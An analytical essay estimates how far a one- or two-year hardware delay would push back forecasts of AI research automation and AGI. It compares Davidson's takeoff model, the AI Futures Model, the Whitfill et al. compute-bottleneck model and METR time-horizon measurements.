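The simple model also assumes that hardware and software speed up equally. In Davidson's simulations, software improves slightly faster near the end. A year before full automation, software doubles every 0.2 years and FLOP per dollar doubles every 0.3. On those figures, hardware accounts for about two-fifths of the growth, so a one-year hardware freeze at that point would cause a delay of about five months. This estimate is rough because each doubling time is a median over separate simulations.

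A larger doubt is whether having less compute for experiments would also slow software research. If it would, as in the last row of the table, the delay moves the forecast back another two or three months. Economists and forecasters disagree about how well research labor can replace compute. *Modeling a Constant Compute Automated AI R&D Process* points out that the estimates differ greatly depending on whether "compute" means all research compute or the scale of the largest experiments.

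### Published runs that vary the inputs

Davidson ranked the model's inputs by how much they change the time it takes to go from 20% to 100%. The AGI training requirement came first and the size of the gap second. The other five inputs concern returns to software research, the difficulty of doing research in parallel, how easily AI can automate research, bottlenecks from unautomated tasks, and the use of longer thinking in place of a bigger training run. Neither chip output nor the price of compute appears. But the ranking doesn't cover how the inputs change the date, and Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* calls the sensitivity analysis "superficial".

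As with Cotra's model, a one-year hardware delay moves the forecast far less than the uncertainty about the requirement does. Davidson gives 2038 for a requirement of 10³³ FLOP, 2044 for 10³⁶ and 2050 for 10³⁹, but he also widens the gap at each step, from three orders of magnitude to four and then six. Each step adds six years, about ten times the effect of a one-year delay.

One published run from a 2025 update of the model directly changes how fast the chip supply grows, by raising the growth of world semiconductor spending after the wake-up from 19% to 40% a year. Takeoff comes only about four months sooner, because full automation follows the wake-up so quickly in the update that extra factories have little time to contribute. A lasting change of that size would matter more in a longer forecast.

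### The 2025 update

The update replaced Davidson's growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements. Training compute was growing 4× to 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency about 3×, so effective compute was growing about 12× a year instead of 2.5×. This change alone moved the model's forecast for full automation from 2040 to late 2034.

The update also lowered the training requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, based on a judgment that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. On Davidson's curve, the training requirement rises by about six orders of magnitude between 1% and 100% automation, so the 2.5% estimate implies a requirement for full automation. The lower requirement alone puts full automation in 2032, and both changes together put it in late 2028.

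| Change to the original model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective compute | Late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The growth rates are much better founded than the 2.5%. The update gives 1% to 10% as a reasonable range and says the true figure might lie outside it. The most aggressive scenario had AI automating all tasks by the end of 2026, which clearly isn't happening.

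As with Cotra's forecast, correcting both growth rates changes the effect of a delay only a little. A one-year freeze leaves effective compute at a quarter of what it would have been, and at 12× growth a year, making that up takes 6.7 months. Making up a two-year freeze takes 13.4 months. A one-year delay would therefore move the late-2028 date to the middle of 2029, and a two-year delay would move it to around the end of 2029. In the update's central scenario, AI can automate at least 20% of AI research tasks by the end of 2026 and half of them by the end of 2027. If that is right, any hardware delay from now on would happen during the crossing.

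The detailed scenarios assume that compute growth slows from 4× a year to 3× in 2027 and 2.5× in 2030. Continuing at 4× would soon require data centers costing hundreds of billions of dollars, which investors are unlikely to fund unless AGI looks very close. The author called the exact numbers hacky but thought they fitted companies' announced data center plans.

Algorithmic progress also slows, at half the rate, from 3× a year to about 2.25×. One reason is that the supply of good researchers may grow more slowly. Another is that companies tend to raise spending on research and compute together, so a constraint on one is likely to affect the other.

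This half-rate rule can test the assumption that algorithms keep improving at the same pace when hardware is delayed. In a complete freeze, the yearly multiplier for compute would fall by three, from 4× to 1×, so the multiplier for algorithms would fall by half as much, from 3× to 1.5×. Effective compute would then grow by 1.5× over the year instead of 12×, a shortfall of 8×, and the freeze would set progress back ten months rather than 6.7. A two-year freeze would set it back 20 months. The author made up the rule for a gradual slowdown caused by limited funding, so it may not suit a late factory, which leaves the research budget intact. But even a modest link between hardware and algorithms evidently changes the effect of a delay more than the fivefold correction to the growth of effective compute does.

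The update also notes that the simulated developer in the original takeoff model seems to retrain its largest AI model continuously and instantly, so it uses every new algorithm immediately. This could lead the takeoff model to understate the effect of a hardware delay. Real training runs take months, and a company whose data center is late may have to choose between training a smaller model now and waiting. The smooth curves don't include the progress lost through that choice.

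### The shape of the automation curve

Users of the interactive version enter the AGI requirement and the size of the gap, and the model calculates the requirement for every lower level of automation from those two numbers. A critic who read the code found that, as a result, raising the requirement for the hardest tasks can lower it for the easiest ones. Suppose someone decides that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute than they had thought, but that 20% automation is exactly as hard as before. They enter 10³⁹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶ and widen the gap from four orders of magnitude to seven. The model then lowers the requirement for 5% automation by more than a factor of ten, which brings the wake-up forward by about two and a half years.

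In a second, opposite example, 20% automation still takes 10³² FLOP, but a clever trick then gives AGI almost at once. The original code delays the wake-up by three years and brings AGI forward by a little over a year. In the critic's rewrite, which keeps the early requirements fixed, the wake-up doesn't move and AGI comes 3.4 years sooner.

According to the critic, Davidson answers that if tasks are bunched closely together above 20%, one should expect them to be more closely bunched below 20% too. That is a sensible default without other information. But the model has a separate input for the upper gap because the two stretches might differ, and the code doesn't match Davidson's expectation that the stretch from 1% to 20% would be at least about as wide as the one from 20% to 100%.

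This is a serious problem for the dates of early milestones. But it hardly changes how far a hardware delay moves the AGI forecast, because the calculation above works for any automation curve, as long as AI speeds up hardware and software by the same factor. A different curve changes when the feedback starts, which can determine whether a delay in a given year comes before or during the feedback. The forecast moves by seven or eight months in both cases.

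The critic's broader objection does apply to the delay. Users change one input of the model and hold the others fixed, but the inputs have connected causes. Late chips might discourage investors or leave researchers unable to run experiments. Either would slow software as well as hardware, and the seven-month estimate would then be too low.

### When investment responds

Davidson sets the growth of investment by hand, with one rate before the wake-up and another after it. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) derives that growth from the choices of a simulated planner. Like the Full Takeoff Model, it turns effective compute into automated tasks and automated tasks into economic output. The planner divides that output each year between consumption and investment in chips, factories, data centers and research, to maximize the value of consumption over time.

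In a model of this kind, a hardware delay could move the date by more or less than the simple formula gives. The planner can respond to late chips by putting more money into software research, which makes up for some of the loss. But later automation also means a smaller economy and less to invest. In an optional version of *GATE*, investors are unsure how much compute automation needs and learn from what AI achieves. A delay that postpones impressive results could then postpone the investment they would have attracted.

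*GATE* also makes it expensive to expand the stock of compute quickly. This slows the build-up, but it doesn't represent a late data center well, because the model's planner can always pay more to expand faster. A company whose building will be ready in a year may not be able to get it sooner at any price.

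## How far does the AI Futures Model move?

In the AI Futures Model, the earlier a hardware delay begins, the more it postpones the Automated Coder. A two-year delay that begins about a year before the Automated Coder is expected postpones it by a little under a year. The same delay beginning three years before probably postpones it by closer to a year and a half. Timing matters because experiment compute is an input to software research in this model. A developer whose chips are late also finds better algorithms more slowly, and the lost progress accumulates over time.

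### How the model dates the Automated Coder

The AI Futures Model follows one leading AI company. The Automated Coder arrives when the company's effective compute reaches a required level. In the model, the company can use only 5% of its compute to run the AI coders, so an AI that would need more than that to replace the engineers doesn't count.

In the first version, from December 2025, the requirement came only from METR's time horizons. The shape of that trend and the time horizon an Automated Coder would need are both very uncertain. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modelers, expects successive doublings of the time horizon to get easier. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, a plain exponential trend would move Kokotajlo's date five years later, to 2034. Kokotajlo has also lowered the required time horizon at 80% reliability from three years to one, which AI Futures Project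 attributes to the impressive performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added two other ways to set the requirement. They prefer the one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2× today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20× for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

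The other new method uses revenue. The leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The modelers guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder and extrapolate the trend to that level. All three methods give similar dates, and each modeler combines them with different weights.

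The May 2028 calculation extrapolates a trend over time, so a hardware delay doesn't change its result. In the full model, uplift and revenue depend on effective compute, so a delay slows both.

### The forecasts so far

The modelers' dates for the Automated Coder moved earlier twice between April and August 2026:

| Forecaster | Median before April 2026 | Median in April | Median in August | 80% interval in August |
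|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | – | – | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |

The August forecasts assume that AI progresses as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. AI Futures Project also notes that the modelers hadn't updated projected compute growth since December 2025, and that Halstead now expects companies to spend more on compute. Faster planned growth would increase the effect of each year of delay.

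In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. This is the point at which a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

The change came mainly from METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues convert into a 1.7× speed-up from AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The team has several possible explanations for this miss but no firm conclusion, which is a reason to treat the model's estimates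 of a delay's effect as rough too.

### From compute to research effort

The AI Futures Project's earlier model counted only labor as an input to software progress. Adding experiment compute delayed the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder by about a year, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. Slower projected growth in compute and staff added roughly another year.

The current model first adds up the coding work of people and AI. The share of coding tasks that AI can automate rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. As in Davidson's model, the tasks that still need people slow down the rest. The model also assumes diminishing returns from more coders working at the same time, so 100 times as much coding labor counts as only ten times as much.

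The model then combines this labor with the compute available for experiments:

**experiment throughput = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)**

Here L is coding labor after diminishing returns, K is experiment compute raised to the power 0.65, and α sets the weight on compute. The median value of ρ is about −0.155, so labor and compute can only partly replace each other. Even unlimited coding labor would raise research effort by at most about 15×, because the coders would have too few chips to test their ideas.

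Research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them, multiplies experiment throughput to give research effort. In the December version, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from an experiment as the median researcher. Software efficiency S then improves according to

**growth rate of S = research effort / S^β**

where β describes how quickly new improvements become harder to find. Better software raises effective compute, which lets AI automate more of the research.

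The company divides its compute in fixed shares between training, experiments and running AI coders, so late chips reduce all three. The basic pass-through formula leaves out the effect on experiments. The modelers estimate from interviews and surveys that ten times the experiment compute gives about 2.5 times the research effort. A hundred times the coding labor gives only about twice the effort, or perhaps three times after allowing for other research labor.

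Experiment compute is growing about 3× a year, and the modelers expect this growth to slow to about 2× by 2030 if AGI hasn't arrived. They expect growth in human labor to slow from 2× a year to 1.5×. At those rates, extra compute multiplies research effort by 1.3 to 1.55 a year, and extra labor multiplies it by 1.1 to 1.2. Compute therefore accounts for about 70% of the growth in effort.

Suppose a company misses one year of 3× growth in experiment compute. Since a tenfold difference in compute changes research effort by 2.5×, a threefold difference changes it by 2.5^0.48, or about 1.55×. Missing two years leaves the company with a ninth of the compute it had planned and reduces its research effort by a factor of about 2.4.

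The company reaches that loss gradually. On the first day of the delay, it has all the chips it had planned. Six months later, its experiment compute is 1.7× below plan, but its research effort is only about 1.24× below. Averaged over the first year, algorithms improve at about 81% of the planned rate, so the company loses about a fifth of a year's algorithmic progress. Over the second year, the average is about 52%, so it loses almost another half a year's progress.

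The loss also continues after the new chips start to arrive. After a one-year delay, the company still has only a third of the experiment compute it had planned for that date, so its research effort remains lower than planned. The loss is limited because the company has made fewer discoveries, so easier ones remain and each improvement takes less effort than it would have on the original path.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) makes research depend more heavily on compute than the AI Futures Model does. It has eight parameters instead of 33 and multiplies powers of labor and compute. At the middle of its parameter ranges, ten times the compute gives almost five times the research effort. Losing one year of its projected 2.6× compute growth would reduce research effort by a factor of about 1.9, compared with less than 1.5 under the AI Futures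 Project's estimate.

METR finds that the relative importance of labor and compute has little effect on the forecast date, because both inputs are growing quickly. This finding can't be relied on for a hardware delay, which stops compute from growing. The parameter values are also educated guesses, based partly on other forecasting models.

### Two runs in which compute stops growing

The modelers have tested what happens when training and experiment compute permanently stop growing. If growth doesn't stop, the Automated Coder arrives in 2030 in the model with Kokotajlo's settings, and superintelligence follows about 16 months later.

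| Compute stops growing | Automated Coder | Time from Automated Coder to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| At the start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |
| At the start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |

If hardware growth stops at the start of 2027, progress toward the Automated Coder becomes about four times slower. Hardware growth supplies roughly half the growth in effective compute, so losing it halves the pace. Software research also slows, because only its labor is still growing. Its pace eventually falls toward 30% of what it would have been, but averages about half over the first 12 years, which reduces overall progress to about a quarter of its original pace.

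This run's nine-year shift is only an upper limit on the effect of a short delay, because the company would not have only its 2027 chips for the next ten years if compute started growing again in 2028 or 2029. The length of the delay is a much tighter limit, since even a complete halt in algorithmic progress would raise the pass-through only to 1.

The run with a stop in 2029 is far more useful because it very closely approximates a two-year delay. In that run, the Automated Coder arrives about 2.2 years after the stop instead of 1.2 years, a shift of one year. With a two-year delay from the same date, compute would start growing again in January 2031, only about two months before the Automated Coder arrives in the run. The delay would therefore shift the arrival by slightly less than a year, a pass-through of about one half.

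Experiment compute stops growing permanently in both runs, so neither shows how a short delay would affect when superintelligence arrives. Once AI does most of the coding, experiment compute becomes the main constraint on research. The modelers think the runs probably understate how much a permanent stop slows this later stage, because the model leaves out AI's contribution to designing better hardware.

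### Why an early delay costs more

A simplified version of the model can estimate the delays that these runs don't cover. Suppose that, without a delay, algorithms improve 5× a year, the rate METR assumes for January 2026. Research effort grows about 1.6× a year, just enough to sustain that rate as new ideas become harder to find. Physical compute grows 2.5× a year in the calculation starting in 2027 and 2× a year in the one starting in 2029, because the modelers expect growth to slow. As before, a tenfold difference in experiment compute changes research effort by a factor of 2.5.

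| Delay begins | Automated Coder was due | Shift from a one-year delay | Shift from a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | March 2030 | About 9 months | About 18 months |
| January 2029 | March 2030 | 5 to 6 months | 10 to 11 months |

If compute permanently stops growing in January 2029, the Automated Coder arrives 2.1 years later in this simplified model, close to the 2.2 years in the full model. If growth stops in 2027, the simplified model gives an arrival date of 2037 and the full model gives 2039, so the simplified model may understate how much an early delay postpones the Automated Coder.

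Lost hardware growth alone pushes the forecast back 4.4 months if a one-year delay comes in 2027, and 3.6 months if it comes in 2029. Slower algorithmic progress adds about 4.5 months for the 2027 delay but only about two for the 2029 delay, which accounts for most of the difference between the total shifts. With a 2027 delay, researchers work with fewer chips than planned for more than two years before the Automated Coder arrives, compared with only about eight months with a 2029 delay.

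In the AI Futures Model, unlike in the basic formula, the compute requirement affects the size of the shift. A forecaster who thinks the Automated Coder needs more effective compute expects it to arrive later, so a delay in 2027 has more time to slow research before then.

### New algorithms and old compute

In the December version of the AI Futures Model, as in Davidson's model, every new algorithm took effect immediately, even in training runs a company had finished years earlier. In reality, a new algorithm helps only with the compute a company spends after discovering it.

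Since August, the model has simulated the leading company's training run explicitly. Effective compute now accumulates as the company trains:

**effective compute added per year = training FLOP per year × current software efficiency**

Suppose hardware had been growing 2.5× a year and then stopped growing for a year, while algorithms kept improving 5× a year. Without the delay, effective compute would have grown 12.5× that year. With it, the old method gives about 9.6×, because it applies the new algorithms to all past compute, and the new method gives about 7.3×. By the new method, the company ends the year 1.7× below its planned effective compute, compared with 1.3× by the old method.

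The old method therefore understates the delay, especially for milestones due soon after the hardware arrives. In the long run, both methods leave the company 2.5× below plan, apart from any loss in research. The basic formula and the simplified calculation above avoid this error because they hold training compute flat during the delay. They slightly overstate the delay for a milestone due immediately, since a company with the same number of chips can keep training.

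With Kokotajlo's settings, the model has given dates before 2030 since April, so the two published runs probably predate this correction and may understate the shift. The corrected version may still understate it because it treats all training as one continuous run. Some advances require a company to train a new model from scratch, which takes much longer when compute is short.

### A tenfold cut in compute

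The modelers used the corrected version to estimate how much AI progress slows when a company loses 90% of its compute for experiments, training and running AI researchers. They measured the time between two levels of AI ability in two cases. In one, compute and labor stop growing when AI reaches the first level. In the other, compute falls to a tenth at that moment and stays there. The median slowdown from the cut is 6×, with an 80% interval of 3.5× to 8×. If the cut comes two years before the Automated Coder, the median is closer to 5×.

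Progress doesn't become ten times slower because research effort falls by less than compute does. But the slowdown is larger than the fall in effort alone. With a tenth of the compute, the company needs better algorithms to reach the same level of ability, and each further improvement is harder to find. If the cut reduces research effort by a factor k, the slowdown settles at about

**N = (k × 10^β)^(1/(1 + β))**

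When experiment compute is almost the only constraint, k approaches 10^0.65, or about 4.5. With β at 0.5, N is then about 5.8, close to the simulated median. The slowdown would range from k, if ideas barely got harder to find, to the full factor of ten, if they got harder so quickly that research produced very little.

Using the sixfold figure to forecast the effect of a late chip factory would greatly exaggerate it. A company waiting for new chips keeps the ones it has. At 2.5× growth a year, a one-year delay leaves it with 40% of its planned compute, and it would take two and a half years without growth to fall to a tenth of the plan. The cut is also permanent, whereas compute grows again after a delay. And the sixfold figure compares the cut with a world where compute has already stopped growing, so it doesn't measure the loss from the missing growth.

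### A delay when the milestone is months away

If the November forecasts are right, a hardware delay that begins in 2027 may still be under way when the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives. Lifland and colleagues put that milestone in July or September 2027, using a simple extrapolation of AI's research taste. Suppose it would arrive in September 2027 without a delay, and hardware stops growing that January. With the same growth rates as above, a one-year delay moves the milestone by about six months and a two-year delay by about eight. The second year adds so little because the milestone arrives about four months into it.

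The full model gives an even earlier date, a median arrival of February 2027, when the forecasters keep only the simulations in which AI was already speeding up progress 1.7× in November. A delay beginning in January would then move that date by less than a month.

These shifts would be smaller if AI has raised the rate of algorithmic progress well above the 5× a year assumed here. They would be larger if the recent acceleration came from additional chips. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that experiment compute is a likely driver of the acceleration. If so, a delay would remove one of its causes, which is another reason the extrapolations to 2027 would fail.

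Tadepalli also objects to the next step in the forecast, from superhuman AI research to AI that outperforms experts in almost every field. Skeptics of short timelines argue that this step may depend on collecting data outside AI research, which automated AI researchers can't easily speed up. If data is the constraint, a one-year chip delay may make little difference to when AI reaches that level.

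## What happens if algorithmic progress itself runs on hardware?

In a model that Whitfill and colleagues published in November 2025, better algorithms come only from experiments, and experiments need chips. A one-year hardware delay therefore pushes back most milestones by nearly a year. Allowing for the human researchers who keep working through the delay lowers the shift to about 11 months for a one-year delay and 22 months for a two-year delay. If algorithms improved just as fast but independently of hardware, a one-year delay would push milestones back by only about six months.

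### From compute to time horizon

The model forecasts METR's time horizon at 50% reliability, Y. It depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A:

**Y ∝ (A × C)^γ**

Whitfill and colleagues infer this power law from past trends. Between 2019 and 2025, both the time horizon and OpenAI's compute grew at steady exponential rates, and in their model this can happen only if γ is constant. They estimate γ at about 0.45, so ten times the effective compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times longer. In terms of growth rates,

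growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A).

Algorithms improve according to a standard equation from the economics of ideas:

**dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ**

Here E is experiment compute, λ describes how much extra experiments help, and β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. More experiments raise that rate, and past progress lowers it because the easy ideas have already been found.

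These two effects come into balance. If E^λ is growing faster than A^β, the ratio rises and algorithms improve faster, until A^β is growing just as fast as E^λ. If E^λ is growing more slowly, the ratio falls and algorithms slow down to match. In the long run, therefore,

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.

Now suppose a developer always devotes the same shares of its research compute to training and to experiments. Both then grow at the same rate as the total, g, and substituting into the equation for Y gives

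**growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g**

Everything in front of g is constant, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

An earlier estimate puts OpenAI's λ/β at about 0.95. At that ratio, if compute grows 4× a year, algorithms improve 3.7× a year and the time horizon doubles every 6.8 months. This is close to the seven-month doubling that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found for 2019 to 2025.

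The fit doesn't show that compute caused the algorithmic progress. Compute, research staff and algorithms all grew steadily over those years, so the same record would also fit if algorithms improved independently of hardware. The paper calls its assumption contestable.

### The effect of a one-time delay

The long-run equation gives a pass-through of exactly 1, because the time horizon stops growing when compute does. But it leaves out the adjustment period, when researchers keep finding improvements during a delay with the chips they already have.

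Rearranging the equation for algorithms shows that A^β rises each year by an amount proportional to E^λ, so it works like a running total of all past experiments. If compute grows 4× a year and λ is 1, that total also grows 4× a year. The paper doesn't give λ separately, but it puts the half-life of the adjustment on the order of months, and λ = 1 makes it six months.

Suppose cumulative research compute is 1 when a one-year hardware freeze begins. If researchers keep adding to it at a constant pace, it reaches 2.4 by the end of the year, compared with 4 without the freeze. Algorithms improve 2.3× that year instead of 3.7×.

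When compute starts growing again, the developer has a head start of 1.4 over a path on which research stopped completely for the year. One year later the total is 5.4, compared with 4 on the stopped path, and after two years it is 17.4, compared with 16. The experiments from the frozen year soon become a small share of all the experiments researchers have run, so algorithms end up almost a full year behind.

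| Milestone was due | Shift from a one-year delay | Shift from a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months after the delay begins | 9.2 months | 18.6 months |
| 1 year after | 10.6 months | 21.2 months |
| 2 years after | 11.6 months | 23.3 months |
| 3 years after | 11.9 months | 23.8 months |

If the adjustment took twice as long, with λ at 0.5, a milestone due a year after the start of a one-year delay would move by about nine months. An early delay postpones milestones more than a late one does, as in the AI Futures Model, but the shifts here are larger because research depends only on compute.

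These figures also assume that the developer keeps the same split of compute between training and experiments. Whitfill and colleagues put training at about a tenth of research compute. A developer waiting for chips could raise that share to a fifth, which would double its training compute and cut its experiment compute by only 11%. At the growth rates above, this would recover about two and a half months. The developer could repeat this only a limited number of times, and might have done it even without a delay.

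### Adding human researchers

In an appendix, the authors let algorithmic progress depend on research labor L as well as experiment compute:

growth of A = (λ/β) × [(1 − α) × growth of E + α × growth of L]

They assume α is 0.67, so a given percentage increase in labor helps twice as much as the same increase in experiment compute. But OpenAI's staff has grown only 1.6× a year, much more slowly than its compute. By their rough calculation, halving compute growth would cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

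If halving compute growth removes 45% of horizon growth, compute accounts for about 90% of that growth and labor for the other 10%. A hardware delay sets back only the part that comes from compute. In the long run, about 90% of the delay therefore passes through to the forecast, which is 10.8 months for a one-year delay and 21.6 months for a two-year delay. The 45% is slightly rounded up. With compute growing 4× to 5× a year, the same inputs give 43% to 44%, and a one-year delay shifts the forecast by 10.3 to 10.5 months.

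The paper also notes that a slowdown in compute might come with a slowdown in hiring, since the same investment pays for both. The original result, with a pass-through of 1, would then hold. A joint slowdown seems likely if investors lose interest in AI, but less so if a chip factory opens late, because AI companies can still pay their researchers.

### The test on two model families

The power law implies that, with the algorithms held fixed, time horizon plotted against training compute should form a straight line on logarithmic axes. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of several sizes that the developer trained in nearly the same way, so the differences between them come mostly from compute.

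Time horizons for most of the models were estimated from scores on other benchmarks. The Llama models were also run on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does it. A single slope was fitted to all 30 data points, which covered about four orders of magnitude of compute. The fit had an R² of 0.906, where 1 would mean that every combination of model family and benchmark followed a perfect line with the same slope.

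The largest models fell below the line. One possible reason is that Meta trained all the Llama sizes on the same amount of text, so the biggest model had too little data for its size and used its compute inefficiently. Replacing each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same training loss, a measure of prediction error, raised the R² to 0.949, but some leveling off remained. The paper reasonably doesn't treat evidence from two model families as decisive.

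For a short hardware delay, though, the shape of this line hardly matters. If the line levels off, long tasks require more compute, but this changes how far the delay moves the forecast only by giving algorithmic progress more time to settle after the freeze.

The assumption that algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute determines how much a hardware delay shifts the AGI forecast. The Llama and Qwen test can't check this assumption because the algorithms barely differ within each model family.

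The fitted slope also gives an estimate of how fast algorithms have been improving. It implies how much effective compute had to grow to produce the historical growth in time horizons. Subtracting the growth in training compute leaves algorithmic progress of about 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 2× to 37×. This estimate includes improvements made after pre-training, but it relies on a slope from only two model families.

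### Why a lasting slowdown costs years

In the paper's own forecast, a lasting slowdown in compute growth delays one-month tasks at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. The paper reconstructs OpenAI's past research spending from tax filings and Epoch AI's data, and uses the company's projections, as reported by The Information, for spending to 2030. It assumes that compute per dollar will keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate and that compute growth after 2030 will stay at its 2029–2030 pace.

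The delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability is about two years, compared with four for one-month tasks and seven for one-month tasks at 80% reliability.

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens at the slower rate. Suppose the growth rate of the time horizon halves at the start of 2028. A milestone due at the start of 2029 needs a year's progress at the old rate, which now takes two years, so it arrives a year late. A milestone due at the start of 2031 needs three years' progress and arrives three years late. An AI's 80% time horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon, so it takes longer to reach one month, and more of its growth falls in the slow period.

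After a one-time delay, by contrast, no milestone loses more than the length of the delay.

If the slowdown lasts, the leveling off at the top of the Llama and Qwen chart does matter. Allowing for it increased the delay in reaching one-week tasks at 50% reliability from two years to seven. This is because each further increase in the time horizon then takes more effective compute than the last, and all of the extra compute has to come during the slow years.

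### The objection from software-only acceleration

If research depends only on experiment compute, more or better researchers can't speed it up, even if they are AI systems. The model therefore rules out software-only acceleration by assumption. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this, find it plausible that compute is the main bottleneck, and limit the model to the period before any such acceleration begins.

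METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, which suggests that AI labor was already speeding up research by late 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's interval for the speed-up as 1.3× to 3×. The public can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

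Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that labor growth had accelerated while compute growth had not. If only compute limited research, the extra labor would have made little difference. Davidson concludes that the finding rules out the strongest bottleneck views, but that compute could still become a bottleneck later. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, may also have contributed to the recent acceleration by making progress temporarily easier.

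The version of the model with labor can show how much this matters. If compute grows 4× a year and research labor keeps growing throughout the delay, the long-run shifts are:

| Growth of research labor per year | Pass-through | Shift from a one-year delay | Shift from a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× (OpenAI's staff) | 0.86 | 10.3 months | 20.6 months |
| 4× | 0.67 | 8.1 months | 16.2 months |
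| 10× | 0.55 | 6.6 months | 13.3 months |

The lower rows probably understate the shift. AI systems that do research run on chips, and they improve partly because developers train larger models, so a hardware delay would also slow the growth of AI labor. As long as AI labor depends on effective compute in this way, it speeds up progress, but that progress still depends on hardware, and the long-run pass-through moves back toward 1.

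That changes if the feedback is strong enough to continue on fixed hardware. Better algorithms would then produce enough additional AI labor to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Using the paper's figures, each doubling of effective compute would have to roughly triple the amount of research labor. The true threshold may be higher, because the paper's formula lets labor replace compute fairly easily. But Davidson thinks a moderate gain in AI ability has recently produced a large increase in labor, so feedback this strong is hard to dismiss. Past that threshold, the model no longer applies and a hardware delay would move the AGI date much less.

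### Time horizons measured in late 2026

OpenAI's projected slowdown doesn't begin until about 2028, so for 2026 the model continues the old seven-month doubling trend. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this trend implied a 50% time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February, up from about five hours for a model released two and a half months earlier.

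Going from 12 hours to a working month of about 170 hours takes nearly four more doublings. At seven months each, AI would get there in the spring of 2028, about a year before the 2029 date on the paper's uninterrupted trend. Doublings have also become faster. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated that the doubling time fell from about 210 days historically to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports a doubling time of four months, which would put one-month tasks in mid-2027.

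This is awkward for the compute-only model, in which time horizons can grow faster only if compute does.

The individual measurements are very uncertain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. Only five of the 31 long tasks in the suite METR (2026) introduced in January have measured human completion times. Since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

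The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every seven months, that factor equals more than eight months of progress, which is more than two-thirds the length of a one-year hardware delay.

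Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This is a reason to doubt that a single power law covers the whole historical record, though above 30 minutes the relation is close to the one METR assumes.

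METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks. AI did worse on tasks that required judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Still, the best recent models had improved on such tasks from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

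The gap is wider on companies' own work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help. That suggests a 50% time horizon of a few hours at most, compared with the 12 hours METR measured for a much older model.

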